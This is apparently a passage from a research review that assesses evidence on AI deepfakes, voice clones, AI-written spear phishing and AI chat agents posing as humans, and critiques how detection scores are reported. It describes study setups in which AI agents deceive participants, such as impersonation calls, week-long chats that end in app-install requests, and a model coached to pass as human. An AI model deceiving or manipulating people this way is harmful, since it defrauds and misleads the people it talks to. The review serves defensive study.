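Edited pictures can also change people's memories of things they saw themselves. For *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and looked at a second set of images. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw them with 12 edited by AI, for example to add a military vehicle or remove a bride's smile. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos, made from the original photographs for one group and from the edited ones for the other.

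Finally, participants answered questions about the original pictures, such as whether they remembered a military presence. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The table gives the average results for the 12 photographs that had an edited version.

| Second set | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 14.9% |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 18.2% |
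| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 14.7% |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

People who saw videos made from the edited photographs gave about twice as many wrong answers as people who saw the originals again. Editing accounted for most of the increase, adding 12.5 percentage points for still pictures and 15 for videos, while turning pictures into videos added 5 to 7. People were also more confident in their wrong answers after seeing the edited videos (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than after seeing the originals twice (4.5).

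Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe these wrong answers as false memories, but many may come from mixing up two similar pictures seen minutes apart. Someone who correctly remembers a military vehicle but forgets which set of pictures it was in would give a wrong answer. A witness could make the same error after seeing an altered photograph of a crime scene, but it is a smaller change to memory than remembering an event that never happened.

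Every image in the second set was labeled as AI-enhanced, but the edits still affected memory. No group saw the edited images without a label, so the experiment can't show whether labels reduced the effect. The labels also didn't specify what had changed, so participants who believed them had no way to know which details to distrust.

The researchers did not test whether a written description of the false details would have had the same effect. Studies of made-up events suggest that it might. In *Face/Off*, Murphy and colleagues (2023) showed people deepfake clips of nonexistent film remakes with different lead actors. Some people later claimed to remember the films, but a short written description produced such memories just as well.

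### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People can also form a false belief by rejecting something genuine. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit this brings to a guilty person. As convincing fakes become more common, that person can more easily claim that a genuine recording is fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, summarize several of their studies, in which politicians gained support, including from outside their own party, by falsely saying that a report of a real scandal was fake. The claim worked better against written reports than against video, where people were less ready to believe it, probably because a reader has to trust the reporter, while a viewer can see the politician speaking. Schiff and colleagues say that video "currently" offers this protection, which may shrink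 as people get used to good fakes. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found no other studies that tested whether politicians benefit from such lies, so the evidence comes from one team.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether falsely labeling a real video as a deepfake makes people doubt it, as a politician's lie might. Some participants read that a genuine recording of an actor playing Carter was a deepfake, then watched it. In the second experiment, they rated Carter's guilt at 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw no warning. About 66% still judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who saw no warning. In the third experiment, the drop was smaller, from 2.00 to 1.56, and could be due to chance. The false label seemed to come from a social media platform, and a politician's own denial may carry less weight.

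The general reminder that deepfakes exist also reduced belief in the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. A detection test would have shown almost no change, even though participants had become less willing to rely on real evidence.

Political loyalty makes genuine evidence easier to reject. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. One genuine clip showed Obama telling Russia's president, near an open microphone, that he would have more flexibility after the election. 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic, compared with 50% of Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to accept a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, at 81% compared with 58% of Democrats.

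This also happens without a politician's prompting. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes Twomey and colleagues' study of Twitter discussions of the war in Ukraine, where the most common kind of misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real footage was fake.

Overall accuracy can hide this harm because extra hits can cancel out extra false alarms. It also treats all mistakes about real items alike. For example, two voters might each see ten genuine clips, five that flatter their party and five that embarrass it. One wrongly rejects two clips of each kind, while the other accepts all the flattering clips and rejects four of the embarrassing ones. Both are right 60% of the time, but the second voter's mistakes all favor their party. To detect this, researchers would have to report false alarms separately for clips that help and clips that hurt the viewer's side.

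A guilty politician may only need people to be unsure whether a recording is real, and a forced choice between real and fake can't measure that uncertainty.

### Sharing and later effects

Researchers usually measure sharing by asking people what they would share. All the sharing experiments in the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* recorded these stated intentions, not what participants posted. Some surveys in the review instead asked people whether they had recently shared a deepfake and later discovered that it was a hoax. This question misses everyone who shared one and never found out. People who are good at spotting fakes may also report more such cases because they discover more of them.

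Sharing is also an unreliable sign of belief, since people post fakes to mock them or to warn others. An experiment would have to ask participants both whether they would share an item and why.

None of the 22 studies in the review followed up with participants. Most showed them one deepfake once and asked about it immediately, when its effect was probably strongest and participants could still remember any warning. In daily life, people may see a fake claim several times, and may also see corrections several times. The immediate results could therefore overstate or understate lasting belief.

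The protection that comes from recognizing a fake could also fade over time. Psychologists call it the "sleeper effect" when a message becomes more persuasive after a delay because people remember the message but forget why they discounted it. Someone who dismisses a fake video of an official taking a bribe might remember a month later only that the official had something to do with a bribe. The review raises this possibility, but none of the studies it covers could test it.

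Follow-up studies are possible. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, retested 1,200 Americans two weeks after lessons on spotting AI images, measuring detection and intended sharing but not belief. The experiments on radical right-wing deepfakes used three waves of questions to look for longer-term effects.

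To test for the sleeper effect, researchers would need to question participants some time after they had recognized a fake. They could show participants a deepfake flagged as fake, then ask half of them to rate the person's guilt immediately and the other half two weeks later. Two more groups, who never saw the video, would give ratings at the same two times to show whether opinions drift anyway. If ratings vary as much as Spearing and colleagues assumed when planning their experiments (a standard deviation of 1.6 points), detecting a rise of 0.3 points between the two viewing groups would take about 450 people in each. Allowing for drift would take about twice as many per group.

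## Evidence on voice cloning, phishing and impersonation

Most of the experiments so far concern items that anyone might come across online. By contrast, a fraudster who clones a voice has to convince only one person, and only until the money is transferred.

Fraud also differs from a feed in that the fraudster chooses the target and may know where they work and who their relatives are. The message seems to come from somebody familiar, such as a manager or a daughter, and usually demands a quick decision. On the phone, the fraudster can answer questions and explain away anything odd. This all helps the fraudster, but every fraud also involves a specific request, which the target can often check through another channel, for example by ringing the daughter on her own number.

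### Two questions about a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked two groups of listeners different questions about the same voices. They took recordings of 220 US residents and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. The clips averaged about five seconds.

One group of 304 people heard two clips in a row, with different words in each, and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not mention AI. The table gives the median listener's answers.

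| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

The clones were convincing, though less so than the real voices. About 59% of listeners recognised the speaker in every pair of real clips, while 27% accepted the clone every time.

The other group, of 300, heard one clip at a time and chose between "real" and "AI-generated". They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of 0.73 and a criterion of 0.09. Their overall accuracy of 64% is close to the 62% average for audio in the meta-analysis described earlier.

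A scam turns mainly on the first question, the one that Arisoy and colleagues asked about faces. Parents who hear their daughter crying on the phone are unlikely to wonder whether AI made the voice. Whether a voice is AI-made isn't a reliable test of a caller in any case, since a human mimic isn't AI and a bank's automated line may be both synthetic and genuine. But when a caller claims to be a relative, noticing that the voice is synthetic nearly settles the matter. (The exception is a relative who has lost their voice and speaks through a clone of it.)

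Listeners who noticed something artificial could still have answered "same person", because the clone did sound like that person, so the 83.3% is not the share of people a clone would fool. The listeners also didn't know the speakers, and compared each clip with one they had heard seconds earlier. Parents would compare a clone of their child's voice with years of memory, which may make them harder to fool, or easier if they hear what they expect. In Arisoy and colleagues' test, deepfakes of well-known people fooled viewers more often than deepfakes of unfamiliar ones.

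*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real as human voices. Fifty people judged 40 human voices and a clone of each. The researchers removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which took away some of the clues that a voice is human. Listeners also rated the clones as more dominant, which might help someone posing as a police officer or a manager. The researchers collected their data in October 2024, and newer clones are probably harder to spot.

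Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for clips of people reading a script and 76.7% for unscripted speech. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. The advice may work better for confirming a genuine caller than for exposing a false one. In the main test, listeners unanimously identified six recordings correctly, all of them real voices with audible mouth clicks, background noise and "ums".

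*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment that, unlike the previous two, involved conversation. It tested *vishing*, or phishing by voice call. AI agents phoned participants who were playing company staff and held some of the company's confidential information. The participants didn't know that the callers were AI. Four groups received increasingly explicit warnings about revealing such information to strangers, to test whether warnings make people more careful. But participants may have guarded a secret in a role-play less closely than they would guard their own savings.

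### Phishing trials

Trials of phishing emails are closer to real fraud, because researchers can send a message to people's own inboxes and record whether they click on the link. Participants do not have to judge whether AI wrote the message, and doing so would help them little, since honest people also write emails with AI.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of phishing email. Ordinary phishing emails, the control, got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails written by human experts got clicks from 54%, as did emails that AI wrote for each recipient individually. The click rate was 56% when a person could correct the AI's emails before they were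 sent.

Even with only about 25 people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the AI's emails and the control. But the tie between the AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 28 percentage points either way. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trial in a journal, so its matching click rates are not a replication.

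The size of the advantage depends on the control email. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial with 112 people, found that 19% to 28% clicked on the control. A 54% click rate would be about two to three times that, instead of four and a half times.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial with 7,741 staff at a German university. The trial was part of compulsory training, so staff had not individually agreed to take part, but the university had told them a week beforehand to expect fake emails.

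| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, because for that group they divided by the number sent. They conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, which probably overstates its effect. The personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none, some of whom may rarely use their accounts. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online, and about 6% clicked. Among similar people, AI personalisation made the click rate about 1.8 times as high.

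The researcher's own emails did far better than the AI's, unlike in Heiding and colleagues' trial. The researcher spent seven minutes on each recipient, while the experts in that trial didn't tailor their email to each person. The AI emails came from fairly small models running on the researchers' own hardware, while Heiding and colleagues used a stronger commercial model. Either difference could explain why the results diverge.

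The click rates, 54% in one trial and about 10% in the other, reflect the setting more than the use of AI. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers were expecting emails, while the university's staff had just had phishing training. Comparisons between emails within a trial are more likely to hold in other settings.

Clicking a phishing link does not always lead to a loss. According to Wong (2026), in *Number of phishing cases drops in Hong Kong*, about 13% of the employees in a drill across hundreds of organisations clicked on a link, and nearly half of those, or about 6% of everyone in the drill, submitted personal data. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports a survey of how convincing people found AI-written phishing messages and what they would do about them. Surveys like this can show which details make a message look suspicious, but people may act differently when they are busy and the message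 is in their own inbox.

### A week of conversation

In a romance scam, the fraudster builds trust over weeks of text messages before mentioning money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested the trust-building stage on 22 volunteers, who agreed to chat with two strangers every day for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent and the other was a university employee. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

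The difference is about six people. If even one volunteer installed only the human's app, the gap would fall short of the usual threshold for significance. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some people may have had more use for the second. Volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas the target of a real scam can stop replying.

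At the end, Gressel and colleagues told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 (91%) correctly identified it. Yet during the week they had trusted the AI more than the human, and nearly all of those who had doubts talked themselves out of them. Gressel and colleagues attribute this result to hindsight. Comparing two partners is also easier than judging one alone.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in South-East Asia, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. Many operations also used face-swapping for short video calls. But nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and experienced staff still took over when it was time to ask for money.

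### What the police figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, of which 22,364 were related to AI. The next table compares the losses, using breakdowns from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and the trade news site PPC Land. In "business email compromise", a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.

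| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |

Calls that seem to come from a relative in trouble, the best-known use of voice cloning, accounted for just over $5 million in losses, according to PPC Land. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older adults' AI-related losses at $352 million. That is 39% of all AI-related losses, about the same as the 37% that people over 60 reported across losses of every kind.

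These figures depend on what victims noticed. Someone who never realised that a voice was cloned has no reason to mention AI, and an AI-written email contains almost no signs that AI wrote it. The 1% for business email compromise could therefore be far too low. Some figures could also be too high, because a victim may mistake a good human mimic for AI or report an investment scheme that only claimed to use AI for trading. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews.

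The number of complaints that mention a cloned voice is roughly a product of four things:

complaints = attempts × share that succeed × share of victims who report × share who notice the clone

Only the number of complaints about cloned voices is known. Suppose 100 people report a cloned voice, half of all victims report the crime, and half of those who report it noticed the clone. There were then 400 victims, but they could have come from 800 calls or from 400,000. If clones improve, a larger share of calls will succeed and a smaller share of victims will notice the clone, so the number of complaints could stay level while the number of victims grows.

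Hong Kong's figures have the same gap, since they count only the attempts that reached the police. RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026) reports that police recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, 2.9% fewer than the year before, with losses of HK$8.1 billion (about US$1 billion). Telephone companies had blocked more than 5.7 million suspicious calls by the end of May 2025, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper (2025), and people don't report calls they never received.

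A few deepfake scams have caused large losses. According to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025), Hong Kong's largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million (about US$19 million), or 2.6% of the city's fraud losses for the period. The scammers used a deepfake to pose as someone the victim knew and diverted transfers of virtual assets. Lo (2024) describes an earlier case in which a company lost HK$200 million after scammers digitally recreated its chief financial officer.

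Individual cases don't show how common deepfake fraud is. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* records that in June 2024 a lawmaker cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams within a year. The security secretary counted three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024). Both figures could be right if most attempts failed or if victims didn't recognise the fakes.

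Complaints also can't show whether a scam succeeded because of AI. A person who paid a caller with a cloned voice might have paid a stranger sobbing on a bad line. Fraudsters impersonated relatives and managers long before they could clone a voice. Measuring the effect of cloning would require a trial like those on phishing. Researchers could recruit families who agree to an unannounced test within the next few months. They could then phone half of the participants with a clone of a relative's voice and half with a stranger's voice, making the same harmless request. If 10% complied with the stranger and 20% with the clone, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

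### Protection that doesn't depend on hearing the difference

Real-or-fake scores are useful here mainly as a warning against judging by ear whether a voice is real. Barrington and colleagues' listeners missed 39% of the clones even though they were concentrating on telling real voices from fake ones. They also called 33% of the real voices AI-generated, so a parent who judged urgent calls as they did would doubt a third of the genuine ones.

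Calling back on a known number works however good the clone is, because the fraudster would have to control that line as well. A false alarm also does little harm, since a relative who really is in trouble will probably answer or can explain later. Firms can require staff to confirm new payment details by calling a known number and a second person to approve large transfers. These rules don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious, and most people in the unprompted experiments did not become suspicious.

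Calling back protects people only against impostors who pose as someone they can already reach. In a romance scam, the fraudster has invented the person, so any number the target has for that person reaches the fraudster. A delay before payment, or a question from somebody outside the relationship, is more likely to help. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes the FBI's "Take a Beat" advice, which asks people to pause and look for warning signs, but targets have to do this while under pressure.

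Police and banks can also intervene when people send money to scammers. In May 2023, Hong Kong police and banks began contacting apparent victims and persuading them to stop paying. The Hong Kong government says the scheme had prevented 7,987 frauds and saved over HK$780 million by March 2026. HSToday reports that a similar FBI programme for victims of cryptocurrency investment scams has notified more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by over $500 million. Both savings estimates come from the authorities that run the schemes and rest on assumptions about how much more people would have paid. Still, these schemes act on the payment, so they can work even when the victim is sure that the caller is genuine.

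Software may catch phishing emails that people miss, though the evidence is mixed. Heiding and colleagues found that an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But a program that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still flag none of 18 about one time in twenty. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. The researchers recommend assuming that somebody will click and limiting the damage, for example by requiring a second login step and restricting what each account can reach.

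## How threat models use detection scores

Policymakers and the public mostly learn about detection scores from expert reports, press releases or headlines. Short summaries tend to leave out the question the researchers asked, and without it nobody can tell which kind of deception a score applies to.

### The 77% in an official report

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI content has become harder to tell from real content since early 2025. Its first supporting figure comes from a study in which people mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time. The report's fuller account adds that this was after a five-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) restates the figure as 77% of participants misjudging text from ChatGPT. People who read only the short versions will probably imagine essays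 or news articles rather than a conversation.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had participants exchange messages for five minutes with either a person or a program and then judge which it was. They tested one group and then a group of undergraduates, and the 77% comes from the undergraduates. The table treats "human" as equivalent to "real".

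| | First group | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Program | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Program judged human | 54% | 77% |
| Real people judged human | 67% | 71% |
| d′ | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Criterion | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The undergraduates judged real people to be human only 71% of the time, a figure the Safety Report leaves out. If half their partners had been programs, they would have been right about 47% of the time. They could not tell people from programs, and they answered "human" about three times in four. d′ fell between the groups, which fits the claim that chatbots have become harder to spot, but this is weak evidence of a trend because both the program and the judges changed.

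Jones and Bergen also told the program to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game seriously, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They chose this prompt because it had worked best in an earlier trial, and they delayed the replies so that the program wouldn't answer faster than a person could type. According to UC San Diego, where the researchers worked, a later model, GPT-4.5, passed as human only 36% of the time without such a role.

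The 77% is therefore the rate at which a chatbot that researchers have coached to seem human can pass for one in a short chat. That matters for romance scams, where the deception consists of making the victim believe they are talking to a person. It is of little use for judging the risk from AI-written articles or phishing emails, because readers seldom ask who wrote them and may be persuaded even when they know an AI did.

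The Safety Report also describes its figure for voices differently in its summary and its main text. According to the summary, listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time, which sounds like a failure to notice AI. According to the main text, they took a clone to be the voice of the person it copied. The figure comes from Barrington and colleagues' question about matching speakers, and listeners asked directly about AI caught 61% of the clones. ASIS International, which represents security managers, gives both results in its magazine but concludes that human review is no longer reliable. The listeners were untrained and heard clips of strangers' voices about five seconds long, so this conclusion may be too strong for staff who can ask the caller questions.

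The Safety Report also says that warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The 21.6% comes from Lewis and colleagues' experiment with the Tom Cruise clips, and the 10.7% seems to describe viewers who got no warning. The two groups answered different questions, so the doubling isn't due to the warning alone.

### A company's quiz

In May 2026 Veriff, which sells identity checks to businesses, published *Most Americans can’t tell a deepfake from reality*. The market research firm Kantar had shown 16 images and videos, half of them fake, to 3,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. Americans averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where guessing would score 0. If the scale is linear, they were right 53.5% of the time.

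Veriff describes this average of 0.07 as statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which can't be true of the people in the survey. Scores between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 1, so the average of 1,000 people has a standard error of at most 0.03, less than half of 0.07. Guessing would also put as many people below chance as above it, but 30% of Americans in the survey scored below chance and 56% above.

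Americans showed only a slight ability to spot synthetic media on these 16 items. A few items may have pulled the average down. In one pair of videos of women, 70% of people picked the deepfake as the real one. They were responding to something in the videos but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and a different pair could have raised the score noticeably.

The result spread quickly, and its meaning changed. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) compared Americans' accuracy to a coin flip, and its reporter got three out of 12 on a quiz. Biometric Update's *Veriff dares you to take the Deepfake Quiz* reported that its writer got ten out of 12 on Veriff's public quiz, where the average is 55%. A sponsored article in VentureBeat went further and presented the survey as evidence of a direct threat to how businesses verify identity. But Kantar tested the public. Banks rely on staff to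 check identities, often with the help of software, and the survey didn't measure their hit rates, which would matter for this kind of fraud.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents and hazards, which software compiles from news stories. Its entry on the Veriff survey, *AI Deepfakes Undermine Identity Verification, Fueling Fraud in the U.S* (2026), has an AI-written summary that attributes significant financial harm to businesses to people's inability to spot deepfakes. Nobody in the survey lost money or committed fraud. The Safety Report's chart of rising incidents involving AI-generated content uses the same database. The chart predates the Veriff entry, but if later charts count such entries, a poor quiz score will become part of the evidence that harm is increasing.

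Some headline figures come from surveys of people's opinions of their own ability, not from tests. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Malwarebytes, in which 85% of adults in five countries said they could no longer tell the difference, up from 66% a year earlier. In Veriff's survey, about half of the Americans said they were confident they could identify manipulated media. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and the answers probably reflect worry and pride as much as skill.

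### What the AI companies measure

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks treat detection scores quite differently.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In the current version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself.

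Neither this definition nor the experiments behind it depend on whether anyone can tell that AI is involved. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to a model about topics such as investments or dietary supplements, and the researchers recorded their views before and after, along with the choices they made. A comparison group read information cards instead. For one group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics towards a hidden goal, but not to invent misinformation or deceive (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026).

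The studies therefore contained no fakes for participants to detect. They measured how far a model could influence people who were already talking to it, which varied by subject and was hardest on health. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it, and says the team will next study sound, pictures and video. Detection could become relevant then, since a model that imitates a person's voice can manipulate someone only if the voice is convincing.

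OpenAI used to track persuasion as a separate risk. Under the first version of its framework, a model would have reached the highest risk level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. That test also concerned action, not detection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category and focuses on three others. The company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

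OpenAI's reason was that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing. He accepted that much of the response has to come from society, but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility. He also reported that OpenAI's model o3, when evaluating the argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Whether to include persuasion depends partly on which harms one has in mind, since a model that persuades slightly better than a person does little damage in one conversation but could do a great deal across a hundred million.

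### A simple model of harm

The steps from meeting a fake to acting on it can be turned into a rough estimate of harm:

harm = attempts × people reached by each × share who attend × share who take it for genuine × share of those who believe and act × loss each

A detection test informs only one term in the loss estimate, the share of viewers who recognize the fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters post 1,000 fake advertisements, each reaching 500 people. If one person in five looks at the advertisement, there are 100,000 viewers. If 40% of them recognize the fake, 60,000 take it for genuine. If 1% of those then pay, and each loses $200, the total loss is $120,000.

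| Change to the example | Total loss |
|---|---|
| None (40% detect the fake) | $120,000 |
| 20% detect it | $160,000 |
| Nobody detects it | $200,000 |
| Ten times as many advertisements | $1,200,000 |
| 0.1% pay instead of 1% | $12,000 |

Halving the detection rate raises the loss by a third, because the share of people who believe the advertisement is genuine rises from 60% to 80%. Making ten times as many attempts raises the loss tenfold. Even if detection failed completely, the loss would be only two-thirds higher than at the start.

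More realistic fakes can't usually push detection all the way to zero in a test, though. People call some real items fake, and if a fake looked exactly like a real item they would call it fake equally often. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, F, and the share who take the fake for genuine is 1 − F. Starting from a hit rate of H, perfect realism can multiply harm by at most:

(1 − F) / (1 − H)

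Cooke and colleagues' participants called 38.8% of synthetic items and 35.4% of real ones synthetic. Perfect fakes would have raised the share they accepted from 61.2% to 64.6%, which would add under 6% to the harm. That is why further gains in realism matter little to this term once people are close to chance. (Some fakes pass as real more often than real items do, and they can exceed this limit.)

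Greater realism matters more where people still notice something wrong with the fakes. In Groh and colleagues' unprompted experiment, participants voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fabricated videos and 6% of the real ones. If fakes became realistic enough to draw no more suspicion than real videos, the share that pass unsuspected would rise from 67.6% to 94%, a 39% increase. The effect is much larger when detection rates start very high. If a filter that stops 99% of fake messages gets worse and stops only 90%, ten times as many get through. This applies mostly to software, because people's scores on current fakes are far below 99%.

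Better generators can also change the other terms. They make each attempt cheaper, which probably raises the number of attempts, and a vivid video may hold attention or persuade better than a clumsy one. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, which is easier to see when the model keeps the terms separate.

The formula also ignores some effects of scale. Ten times as many posts won't reach ten times as many people if they compete for the same attention, and banks or platforms may respond to a large campaign when they would ignore a small one. The formula assumes that nobody who recognizes a fake acts on it, although half the people who recognized a deepfake confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments still relied on it. If people who spot the fake advertisement were half as likely to pay as the rest, reducing detection from 40% to 20% would raise the loss by only an eighth.

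For some harms the fourth term drops out altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that sexual images of children cause harm even when everyone knows that AI made them. The same is true of sexual deepfakes of adults who did not consent. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. (The Safety Report also repeats an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but the estimate dates from 2019.)

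Some terms are also more uncertain than others. The share of people who accepted a deepfake as genuine ranged from about 30% in Arisoy and colleagues' test to 61% for Cooke and colleagues' synthetic items, roughly a factor of two. In phishing trials, the share who clicked ranged from about 4% to 54%, and a click is only the first step toward a loss. The number of attempts is often not known even to within a factor of a hundred, so a more precise detection score would hardly narrow an estimate of total harm.

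### Three threats, term by term

The table lists the kinds of study that inform each term of the formula for three threats. In the third threat, people reject genuine evidence, so the formula counts real recordings instead of fakes, and the fourth term becomes the share of people who mistake a real recording for a fake.

| Term | Mass false content | Targeted impersonation | Rejection of real evidence |
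|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Platform audits, for chosen keywords only | Empty, since police count only what victims report | Empty |
| People reached | View counts | One person or one office | View counts, where they exist |
| Share who attend | Empty, apart from related work on browsing | Unmeasured for calls, partly measured for emails | Empty |
| Share who judge it genuine (or fake, in the last column) | Unprompted experiments | Tests that ask whether this is the named person | False alarms, especially in unprompted experiments |
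| Share who believe and act | Belief experiments, but almost nothing on action | Phishing trials for clicks, nothing for cloned voices | Experiments with false labels and denials, but nothing on action |
| Loss each | Empty | Police complaints | Empty |

For mass false content, the best evidence on the fourth term comes from people who didn't know they should look for fakes, and forced-choice scores are a poor substitute. The terms that have no estimates are a bigger problem. A false belief about a candidate has no obvious monetary value, and researchers who measure what people believe rarely track how they vote or whom they tell. Average reach is also hard to use. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit, the mean number of views per deepfake was 50 times the median, so an estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the few with very high view counts.

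The best evidence on forged calls from a manager or relative comes from Barrington and colleagues' question about matching speakers, though it still needs repeating with voices that listeners know. Attention is less of an obstacle for these calls, because most people listen to a relative in trouble. The FBI's figures give an average loss of about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, but investment fraud accounts for most of that money. The number of attempts and the share of targets who pay remain unknown, so multiplying a voice-clone score by a loss figure leaves out two of the largest uncertainties.

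If the threat is that people reject genuine evidence, making them more suspicious of all videos makes it worse. Suppose a campaign makes viewers ten percentage points more likely to call any video fake. In a feed of 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, viewers would catch ten more fakes but doubt 990 more genuine videos. Whether the campaign helps overall depends on how much harm each missed fake and each doubted genuine video causes. It would look successful if it were judged only by the share of fakes people caught.

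A politician who denies a genuine recording only needs listeners who know that good fakes exist, so this threat doesn't depend directly on the number of fakes. News stories about people's poor detection scores could therefore add to this threat, though nobody seems to have tested whether reading such a story makes people doubt real footage. Ternovski and colleagues found that a general warning about deepfakes had this effect, so the worry is reasonable.

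### Is laboratory accuracy an upper limit?

Researchers often argue that people must do worse in daily life than in a test. Jones and Bergen write that their results probably set a lower bound on deception outside the laboratory, because people there may not be alert to the possibility of deception or may have other things on their minds. If so, laboratory detection scores are an upper limit on how well people detect deception in daily life.

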